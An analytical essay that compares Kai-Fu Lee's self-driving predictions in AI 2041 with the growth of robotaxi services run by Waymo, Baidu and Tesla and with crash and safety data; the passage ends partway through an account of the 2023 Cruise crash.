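# Kai-Fu Lee's self-driving forecasts in AI 2041 and the record of robotaxis

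## What Lee and Chen forecast in 2021

*AI 2041* (2021), by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan, is a book of ten short stories about life with artificial intelligence in 2041. Chen wrote the stories, and Lee wrote an essay after each one to explain its technology. The sixth chapter, "The Holy Driver", is about self-driving cars, and its essay covers full autonomy, smart cities and the ethical and social questions they raise. In talks and interviews around the book's publication in September 2021, Lee also forecast the order in which cars would stop needing human drivers, and roughly when. Robotaxis, which are taxis driven by software, now run in several countries, so parts of his forecast can already be checked.

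Lee is a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China and held executive posts at Microsoft and Apple before he started Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm. Chen is a science fiction novelist and a former Google colleague of Lee's. In the introduction to their book *AI 2041*, Lee says he first drew up a "technology map", estimating when each technology would mature, how long companies would need to gather the data for it, and what regulation or other obstacles might slow it down. Chen then invented characters and plots to fit the map. Lee writes that the stories rest on technologies with a "greater than 80-percent likelihood" of arriving by 2041. He says he mostly extrapolated from existing technology and may have overestimated or underestimated some of it.

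### The levels of automation

Engineers grade self-driving on a scale from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. At L0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from software. At L1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At L2 it does both, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road. At L3 the car drives itself in some conditions and the human may look away, but must take over when an alert sounds. In its review of *AI 2041*, getAbstract, a publisher of book summaries, describes a similar progression from software that gives alerts to software that drives while a human stays ready for emergencies.

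L4 and L5 cars drive without that human ready to take over. An L4 car does so only within its operating domain, the places, roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. If it reaches the edge of that domain or something breaks, it has to bring itself to a safe stop. An L5 car can drive wherever and whenever a competent human driver could, including on a mountain lane in heavy rain if such a driver could manage it.

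A taxi with an empty driver's seat may therefore be L4 or L5, and a passenger crossing town on a clear day could not tell which. The levels differ in which trips the car can make. A missing steering wheel does not show that a vehicle is L5, since an L4 shuttle that circles a single campus can also do without one.

People often confuse L4 and L5. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted that within a year a million of his company's cars would drive so reliably that nobody would need to pay attention. The journalist Victor Luckerson took this to mean L5, in a passage that the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. L4 would have been enough for a taxi service in chosen cities. Lee's shorthand for L5 is a car with no steering wheel that can go "anywhere to anywhere". Going anywhere is the harder requirement, and ten thousand driverless taxis in one city would not meet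 it.

### "The Holy Driver"

The story's hero is Chamal, a talented and cocky young gamer from Sri Lanka who joins a mysterious Chinese project. In Lee and Chen's *The Holy Driver* (2022), an excerpt printed in the magazine *Motor Trend*, he tops the training centre's rankings and begins to receive missions. These range from the outlandish, such as an alien invasion, to the uncomfortably realistic, such as a terrorist attack that makes roads crumble and cars crash into one another. Chamal thinks it is all a driving simulation, and only slowly begins to suspect that something about it is real.

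In the central mission, a disturbance on the sea floor near Java sends a ten-metre tsunami towards Singapore and paralyses the city's automated transport, according to tianpan.co's *AI 2041*, an unofficial chapter-by-chapter summary. The wave is six minutes away, and more than a hundred self-driving cars are stranded with passengers inside. Chamal and other "ghost drivers", humans who take control of self-driving cars remotely in an emergency, have to steer them to evacuation zones. Chamal jumps from car to car, steering each for a few seconds, but the water still carries some of them off. He loses points for every lost car, and his family needs the money he earns from points because his father drove for a living before self-driving cars spread.

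Days later, still exhausted, he sees news footage of a tsunami in Kanto, Japan. The road, the positions of the cars and the debris all match his mission. The game had apparently changed little more than the name of the place. When he confronts the company, he learns that it calls the work a game because people drive better when they believe they are in a simulation than when they know that lives depend on them. The deception can hurt the drivers. A decade earlier, his uncle Junius was driving emergency supplies through an earthquake zone by remote control when a boulder crushed the vehicle. The force feedback in his equipment was set so high that it gave him a lasting leg injury.

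As a reward, Chamal travels to Shenzhen. In tianpan.co's retelling, L5 cars fill the streets there. They part within seconds to let an ambulance through, and all reroute at once for a city marathon. Sensors along the roads exchange data with the cars and with a central system.

By the SAE definitions, the fleet Chen describes looks more like a very good L4 system than the L5 it is labeled. During the tsunami, a human can drive the stranded cars to safety and the software cannot, so those cars fall short of L5 unless physical damage, rather than a limit of the software, has stopped them. And if the cars need Shenzhen's sensors to drive, their operating domain is limited to the city, which would also make them L4.

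Chen's ghost drivers practise remote driving, in which a distant human steers, brakes and accelerates the car directly. In remote assistance, the distant human only answers queries from the software or suggests a path, and the software keeps driving. Robotaxi companies also employ remote staff, and how much of Chen's idea has come true depends on which of the two jobs those staff do. Lee does not mention remote drivers in his dated forecast. The tianpan.co summary presents them as a realistic interim remedy for emergencies, but does not make clear whether that judgement is Lee's or the summariser's, so it is safest to treat the ghost driver as Chen's fiction.

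### Lee's timetable and his reasons

In *Kai Fu Lee*, a talk that the lecture organiser How To Academy posted on 13 December 2021, Lee said that L5 was "probably about 20 years away". He expected companies to spend maybe the first ten of those years running autonomous vehicles in steadily harder settings and collecting data, starting with highways and then buses on fixed routes. Later in the talk he gave a longer sequence of forklifts, outdoor transport of goods, trucks, buses and finally cars. Work on robotaxis would follow the first ten years, along with new laws, a public that had grown comfortable, and fewer casualties than in 2021. He estimated 20 years, "maybe even longer", because all that "can take a long time". He expected that at some point after that, people would lose the right to drive on highways and perhaps on any road.

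His reasons have to do with data. A bus is harder than a car for a person to drive but easier for software, because it keeps to a fixed route of perhaps 50 stops on wide, well-paved roads, and the company can choose a city with decent weather. A car that goes anywhere will meet situations that no fleet has recorded. Lee's example is a small creature crossing the street, which could be a baby or a puppy. No autonomous vehicle has data on that choice, he says, "so how is it ever going to learn that?" His other examples are winding mountain roads and a country road broken up by an earthquake. Engineers call such rare situations edge cases, and Chen's tsunami is an extreme one. According to getAbstract's review of the book, a car has to be ready for every possible circumstance, but the data for that would be immense and how to collect it remains unclear.

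Lee points to Tesla's Summon feature, which brings a parked car to its owner, to show that data solves problems. It worked poorly at launch and then, he says, "extremely well" once Tesla had gathered more data and sent out updates.

This argument has a gap. Bus routes are easy because the baby and the broken mountain road rarely appear on them, so years of bus data will contain few examples of either. Practice on easy roads should improve routine driving, such as keeping in lane and anticipating other drivers, but may do little for rare events. A company that wants to learn about city streets could just as well start there, with a safety driver, an employee in the car who can intervene. Summon is also weak support, since a car moving slowly across a car park faces little of what worries Lee. His order of stages makes sense as a business plan, but the technology doesn't require other companies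 to follow it.

Lee was inconsistent about a second condition, changes to the roads. At COSM, a technology conference, on 11 November 2021, he said he believed "firmly" that truly autonomous cars would require changes to highways and cities. Mind Matters' *COSM 2021* quotes his example of Chinese cities that are separating pedestrians from cars, which makes it possible to launch autonomous vehicles there. In the How To Academy talk, he said only that smart cities and highways "can make it faster". He said a road could warn a car that it is swerving or that there is an accident out of sight ahead. Cars could warn each other of a burst tyre, or negotiate a payment for right of way, with one offering ten cents and the other asking for a dollar. *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live* (Lee, 2021), an extract from the book in *Time* magazine, sets the price at five cents and describes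 cars passing two inches apart without risk.

The verdict depends partly on whether rebuilt roads are required or merely helpful. Cars that can drive themselves only where a city has fenced off pedestrians are L4, however many cities do this. Lee's stronger claim, from COSM, that rebuilt roads are required could also be refuted quickly, because a single large driverless service on ordinary streets would count against it.

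### How firm the dates are

Lee's date for robotaxis is less clear than his date for L5. Taken literally, his remark in the talk means that he expected the main work on robotaxis to begin around 2031. That forecast was already doubtful when the book came out, because paid rides without a safety driver existed in Phoenix, Arizona. He may have meant taxis able to go anywhere, at L5, since he was explaining why L5 would take 20 years when he made the remark. But he never says so, and in an interview that autumn he described robotaxis simply as the step after minibuses, with no ten-year wait between them. The literal reading fits his words better, but the L5 reading should also be considered when judging the forecast.

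Lee's L5 date is also imprecise. The book's general standard is a likelihood above 80 percent by 2041, but the talk's "probably about 20 years", with "maybe even longer" added, sounds closer to even odds. If L5 has not arrived by 2041, the talk will have been roughly right, while the book will have been overconfident to the extent that its 80 percent covers the L5 cars of Shenzhen. Lee was vaguer still before the book's publication, when he told the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in its *2041 envisioned*, that AI would take routine jobs first, "and soon, perhaps, even driving".

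Lee writes in *Time* that autonomous cars will become "the safest drivers on the road" and will eventually cut traffic deaths by 90 percent. This is his largest safety claim, but it can't be tested yet because he gives no date. In his talk, he says robotaxis will win general acceptance only after casualties fall below today's level, a condition that is easier to check.

Lee had a financial interest in the subject. *“AI 2041” Co-Author Kai-Fu Lee Talks About AI’s Sweeping Future* (Flannery, 2021) quotes him as saying that "we" had invested in four companies in automated driving. One worked on transport at airports, another moved crates at ports, a third sold add-on products that help drivers and gather data, and the fourth made robot minibuses and was deploying them in three cities that year. In his talk Lee showed a minibus about to go into full deployment in three Chinese cities, very probably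 the same one. He had therefore invested in the kinds of vehicles he expected to succeed first. He may simply have invested according to his beliefs, but the investments are a reason to discount his confidence in buses and closed sites. They are a weaker reason to discount his caution about robotaxis, although an investor in minibuses does gain if others think robotaxis are far off. He told Flannery that his companies would not need to wait 10 to 15 years for revenue.

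Lee had shown that caution before. When Musk made his prediction in 2019, Brooks proposed on Twitter to count the Tesla taxis in service on 31 December 2020, with three conditions: no safety driver, paying members of the public who choose their own destination, and ordinary streets with human drivers on them. Brooks predicted zero. Lee replied that if a million Tesla robotaxis were running in 2020 "I will eat them", and invited Brooks to eat half. Lee won, but the bet was safe and proves little about his skill at longer-range forecasts. He expected driverless cars much later than Musk did, but sooner than Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who in Brooks's post expects them to join the roads slowly over 30 to 50 years.

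### The claims in testable form

The table puts the forecasts in a form that evidence can support or undermine. Only the last row comes from the fiction.

| Claim | Whose it is | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways and fixed-route buses come first, robotaxis later | Lee, How To Academy talk | Driverless buses and highway vehicles reach regular service well before robotaxis do | Robotaxis carry the paying public in large numbers while driverless buses are still on trial |
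| The main work on robotaxis starts around 2031 | Lee, same talk | Until then, robotaxis stay small or keep safety drivers | Large paid services run without safety drivers years earlier |
| L5 arrives around 2041, perhaps later | Lee, same talk | Operating domains widen through the 2030s but do not disappear | A car drives anywhere a human could long before 2041, or domains stop widening |
| Autonomous cars need modified roads and cities | Lee at COSM, in Mind Matters | Companies launch only where cities separate pedestrians or install roadside signals | Large services run on ordinary streets |
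| Casualties fall below today's level before wide acceptance | Lee, How To Academy talk | Regulators and riders hold back until crash data favour the software | Services spread widely before such data exist |
| Distant humans take the wheel in emergencies | Chen's fiction, in tianpan.co's summary | Remote staff steer moving cars out of danger | Remote staff only advise, and the software drives or stops the car |

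## Where driverless taxis operate, and how that fits Lee's stages

Lee expected robotaxis to come after highway vehicles and buses, so this section starts with how many robotaxis exist and where they run. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet; Apollo Go, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu; and Tesla. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise carried passengers in San Francisco until an accident in 2023, and GM gave up on robotaxis the following year.

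Regulatory filings and company statements are good evidence of how much these cars drive. But a ride total doesn't show whether the trips were safer than trips with a human driver, whether they made a profit, or how much remote staff helped. The units also vary, since a "city" may be a whole metropolitan area or a few suburbs, and "autonomous miles" may include miles with an employee on board.

### Waymo

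Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. By February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas and planned to launch in 20 new cities that year.

Waymo had added about eight of them by 1 September, when it started in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities in total. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, also lists 14, or 15 if San José is counted separately from San Francisco. Launch dates can mislead because new cities open in steps. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo first accepted riders who had signed up in advance, then opened the service to everyone on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

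Herger's figures add up to at least 3,800 cars. More than 1,200 were around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, while San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had dozens each.

California has the most detailed records, because its Public Utilities Commission makes robotaxi companies file data every quarter. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the filing for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record, 50 percent more than in September 2025, but the weekly rate was only about 8 percent above the previous peak, in April. July and August were weaker, at around 288,000 rides a week, and the quarter's 4.08 million rides were 3 percent below the previous quarter's. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with a pause of more than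 two months in freeway driving, which Waymo resumed gradually from the end of July.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 47.9 percent of them without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, so some of this is unavoidable. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new territory, or that the partial return to freeways left them badly spread out. According to the filing, remote staff also helped cars at 161,824 stops, about four for every 100 rides.

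Waymo aims to provide a million rides a week across the country by the end of 2026. Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, would put Waymo close to that goal. But the estimate assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, and the state filing implies fewer than that for all of California in July and August.

A lower figure is more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Waymo drove 50.7 million miles nationally without a driver in the second quarter. Hubbard's growth figures imply about 28 million miles in California in the same quarter, or 56 percent of the total. California has a similar share of the cars in Herger's fleet list. If California also had that share of the rides, Waymo was providing roughly 640,000 rides a week nationally in September. The new cities may have raised that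 number since, but Waymo would have had to grow by more than half in about three months to reach a million by the end of December.

### Apollo Go

Baidu built its largest driverless operation in Wuhan, a city of more than 13 million people in central China. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing gave Baidu China's first permits to charge for rides in cars with no employee on board. The Wuhan service began with five cars, which ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in a 13-square-kilometre area of a development zone. By mid-2024, Baidu had more than 400 cars in the city, some still with staff on board, and a service area of about 3,000 square kilometres. According to Baidu, 55 percent of its Wuhan rides were fully driverless in the first quarter of 2024, and 70 percent were in April.

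That summer a Wuhan taxi company petitioned the city to restrict the robotaxis, and taxi drivers complained that they were losing their income. Apollo Go was charging as little as 4 yuan for trips that started at about 18 yuan in an ordinary taxi. The protests are evidence that the service had become a serious competitor. But with fares that low, its ride totals are little evidence of whether it could cover its costs.

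Baidu reported 899,000 rides across all its cities in the second quarter of 2024, and 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports distance instead of rides, at about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles). That is less than Waymo drove in California alone, and it may include cars with staff on board. The 2026 figures also follow a mass stoppage in Wuhan in March and a freeze on permits. Baidu's Apollo Go is still China's largest robotaxi operator, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

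杨 puts Apollo Go in 30 cities, but that number counts tests as well as commercial services. In Dubai, the company runs a driverless commercial service and doubled its fleet during the quarter. In Hong Kong, it is testing empty cars on the airport island. In London, safety operators ride in the cars, and trials began in the borough of Brent, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). Public rides there are due to start in 2027.

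### Tesla

Tesla has run taxis with an employee on board and taxis without one, and it also sells driver-assistance software for private cars. It doesn't always distinguish between the three in its announcements.

Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla began with employees at the wheel. The first public rides without a monitor began in Austin on 22 January 2026, in what Tesla's head of AI called "a few" cars (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026). By August, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026).

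Tesla's unsupervised mileage has grown fast since then. In July, Tesla counted 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total had reached a million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, gives almost 3.2 million kilometres, or 2 million miles, by the end of that month.

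On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether the total includes supervised driving. If it doesn't, the fleet must have averaged nearly 900,000 miles a week in October and November. Its best week up to late October was 558,000. Tesla had been reporting double-digit weekly growth, so the higher average is possible, but the announcement doesn't establish it.

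The number of cars is also uncertain. Kothari cites a count of more than 1,300 from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with riders' sightings. State registrations are higher. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reports that Tesla had 1,507 cars registered in Texas on 17 November, against 1,321 for Waymo, but notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. By the end of the month, Tesla's list included 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat taxis without a steering wheel or pedals. Riders had spotted only 518 of them, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026), though this is a minimum because they will have missed some. Waymo's registrations may also include cars not yet in service, since Herger's September list had only about 500 cars in its four Texas cities.

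None of these counts separates cars with an employee on board from cars without one. IT之家 reports that the Model Y taxis in Dallas have run around the clock since 11 November with no safety employee in the driver's seat. That does not rule out an employee sitting elsewhere in the car, as Tesla's first monitors in Austin did.

Tesla's private cars are far more numerous. 苏 reports 1.74 million active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised), 67 percent more than a year earlier. The cars are L2 and the owner is still the driver, so none counts as a robotaxi.

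Musk's promises have usually been ahead of actual driverless service. His latest, for private cars, comes from Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, which Lambert (2026) covered in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

| Promise | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| A million robotaxis | 2020 | None that year |
| Paid rides in Austin without supervision | June 2025 | Paid rides on time, but with an employee in every car |
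| Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin and the Bay Area, with employees on board |
| No monitors in large parts of Austin | End of 2025 | A few cars in January 2026, apparently the whole fleet by August |
| Customers' own cars driving unsupervised | End of 2025 | Not yet; Tesla now promises it for 2027 |

Tesla eventually delivered driverless rides, and its delay in Austin was months rather than years, but it remains much smaller than Waymo. In October Musk said the race "was never a real contest" after Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, against 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert notes that the Waymo figure was a weekly average from April to June. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in those months, seven times Tesla's best.

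### Lee's order of stages

Driverless taxis ran in cities before they ran on highways. Waymo had carried the public around Phoenix for five years before it offered passengers freeway rides in November 2025, and it suspended them for part of 2026. Driverless trucks were late as well. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

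Lee ranked settings by how hard they are to drive in, and by that measure highways look easy because they have no crossings and few pedestrians. He gave less weight to how dangerous a mistake would be. A taxi that can't handle a situation on a city street can often slow down and stop, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, and a loaded truck needs a long distance to stop. This is probably much of the reason companies approached highways so cautiously.

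Buses are not ahead of taxis either. Most driverless shuttles are slow and run on campuses, in resorts or on short loops, and none provides anything like Waymo's 51,000 rides a day in California. Companies also found ways to collect data that Lee's sequence left out. Waymo learned city driving in cities, with safety drivers. Baidu now supplements road tests with a simulator that it says can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, which Reuters describes as equal to about three years of testing with one car. A simulator can produce rare events on demand, though simulated emergencies may differ from real ones.

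Lee was right that companies would start somewhere easy and expand, but wrong about which vehicles would do it. Waymo started in dry suburbs with wide streets, and Baidu started with a daytime service covering 13 square kilometres.

### Did the roads have to change?

Lee's claim that autonomous cars would require changes to highways and cities has not held up well. Waymo drives on ordinary streets among human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, without needing cities to fence anyone off or install transmitters. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that in late October the company announced almost 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas, to open within a week. It could not expand that quickly if someone had to rebuild the streets first.

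Wuhan is closer to what Lee described. About 100 kilometres of road in its development zone had sensors and 5G links by the time Baidu's driverless service started there. The equipment may have helped the cars detect traffic around corners or read traffic lights. It may also have helped Baidu win permits, since officials who had paid for smart roads had a reason to want driverless cars on them. But Baidu's cars carry their own cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the service spread far beyond the zone. Wuhan therefore fits Lee's weaker claim, that smart roads can bring driverless cars sooner, but it doesn't show that the cars need such roads.

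Current fleets disprove his stronger claim unless by "truly autonomous" he meant L5, which none of them has reached.

### Why thousands of driverless cars are still L4

Waymo's cars can only pick up and drop off passengers inside areas that the company has prepared. It first builds detailed maps of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, which the software compares with what the sensors detect. The areas on Herger's list add up to about 1,600 square miles. With October's expansion the total is around 1,850, or roughly one two-thousandth of the land area of the United States. The areas contain a much larger share of the country's population, but they mostly don't connect. For example, a passenger can take a Waymo across Dallas or across Houston, but not from one city to the other.

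The domain also changes with conditions. Waymo suspended rides in the Bay Area during flash-flood warnings in December 2025, and the freeway pause kept the taxis off freeways for more than two months while they continued to run on other roads. L4 allows such withdrawals, but L5 allows them only when human drivers couldn't continue either.

The Cybercab could be mistaken for L5 because it has no steering wheel, which was half of Lee's shorthand for that level, but in early December it was working only in Austin and Dallas. Owners can use FSD (Supervised) on most roads in the country, but only while they watch the road. L5 requires a car to operate without a driver, as the Cybercab does, across the range of roads where owners can use FSD (Supervised). Adding more cities to an L4 service doesn't guarantee that anyone will reach L5.

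### Two readings of the timetable

Read strictly, Lee's forecast has the main work on robotaxis beginning around 2031. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had already driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, so on that reading the forecast was off by about ten years.

On the most charitable reading, Lee meant that robotaxis would become an ordinary way to travel in the 2030s, which could still happen. Uber reported about 3.5 billion trips worldwide, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025. Waymo's 4.08 million California rides a year later were roughly a thousandth of that. Reuters cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China's robotaxi fleet could reach a million vehicles by 2035, well within Lee's second decade.

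The strict reading deserves more weight, because Lee was describing when the work would happen and in what order, and he gave no threshold for adoption. On the generous reading, his timetable could still be right about the 2030s, but a city official relying on it in 2021 would have had no warning that driverless taxis would be competing with local drivers within three years, as they were in Wuhan.

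## What crash data and official investigations show

Lee said robotaxis would win general acceptance only after casualties fell below the level of 2021. Checking that requires each company's number of serious crashes and miles driven. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail for a close comparison with human drivers. For Cruise and Tesla, most of the evidence comes from investigations, which can also show why a car did the wrong thing and whether the company was honest about it.

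### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts its crashes over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its researchers calculate a human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. They weight this rate towards the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. They then multiply it by Waymo's miles to estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

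The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A Waymo that travels 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has the same rate. Dividing human crashes by human miles would make the Waymo look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

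| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are approximate because they allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human rate as exact. The last row is the least certain, because Waymo includes a serious crash only once it has the police report and lists the rest as "unknown". Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 percent.

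Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists against an expected 65. An earlier journal article by Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues at Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found the same 96 percent reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent.

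Rear-end collisions fell by only 48 percent, from 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Although the software can avoid hitting the car in front, it has little control over whether another driver hits the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

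### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has a stake in these results. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It covers 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The researchers read the reports of 977 incidents involving L4 cars from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. This excluded the scrapes that companies must report but human drivers usually don't.

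Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The study isn't fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and companies wrote the crash reports.

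*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the mileage problem by examining only the kinds of crashes automated cars have, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while for human drivers the two are equally common. The ratio is similar without Waymo, though very uncertain. This method can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do. Jang also found that company narratives can mislead. A language model that read them recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact damage pointed to the automated car as the striking vehicle.

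The choice of human benchmark affects the results more than who wrote the study. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Most of the gap probably arises because Waymo weights its figure towards the dense districts it serves and adds an estimate for unreported crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area and make no such addition. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because its cars drive in those districts, but it makes the reduction look larger. Across all cities, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is still 55 percent below the human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues use, even though Waymo's count includes alleged minor injuries. The 82 percent reduction could therefore be too high, but a different benchmark is unlikely to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

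Underreporting is a smaller problem. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. The airbag comparison still shows an 82 percent reduction with no such adjustment.

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or in old cars without modern safety equipment. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, therefore also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than the newer ones, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. However, nobody has a good local crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody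 records how many miles they drive.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because they have no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in the driverless crashes they studied were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes injury. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. This is a good answer, because crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

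### Deaths

The United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, and 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). At the 2025 rate, there would be about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. But that rate covers every kind of road, and it counts people who died, not vehicles in fatal crashes. Data from Teoh and colleagues show that human drivers on surface streets in Waymo's cities were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, about six Waymos would have been in fatal crashes by June 2026.

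In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a stopped, empty Waymo in San Francisco, according to the website Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, slowed to turn right and yielded to a pedestrian, and a motorcycle struck its rear corner. According to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the rider fell into the road. Another car then hit him, and he died in hospital.

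Even if there were no other deaths, two where six were expected is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6 times in 100. A third death followed in August 2026, after the period these figures cover. A car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Lee's forecast of 90 percent fewer road deaths therefore remains untested.

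Waymo now meets Lee's condition for injuries in the cities it has studied. But that evidence came after it opened its taxi service to the public in 2020. Its cars drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a driver that year, far too few to prove anything about injuries. Lee may still be right about general acceptance, which is a higher standard than permission to operate.

### What Waymo's crash rates miss

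One Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp with no shoulder. According to Understanding AI, four vehicles drove around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

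Waymo's comparison leaves this crash out because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. Police databases don't count untouched vehicles either, so including them for Waymo alone would be unfair. But a car that stops in a bad place can cause a crash without being touched, and stopping in bad places is the main weakness Understanding AI found.

Crash rates are also a poor measure of dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Other Waymos had passed school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after that date. The agency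 opened an inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026 (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query…*). Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Even so, failing to fix a fault that could kill a child counts seriously against the company, whatever its average crash rate.

### Cruise and the crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 that evening, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in central San Francisco. When the light changed, both moved forward as a woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the robotaxi's path and drove away. The robotaxi braked too late to slow much, hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath.

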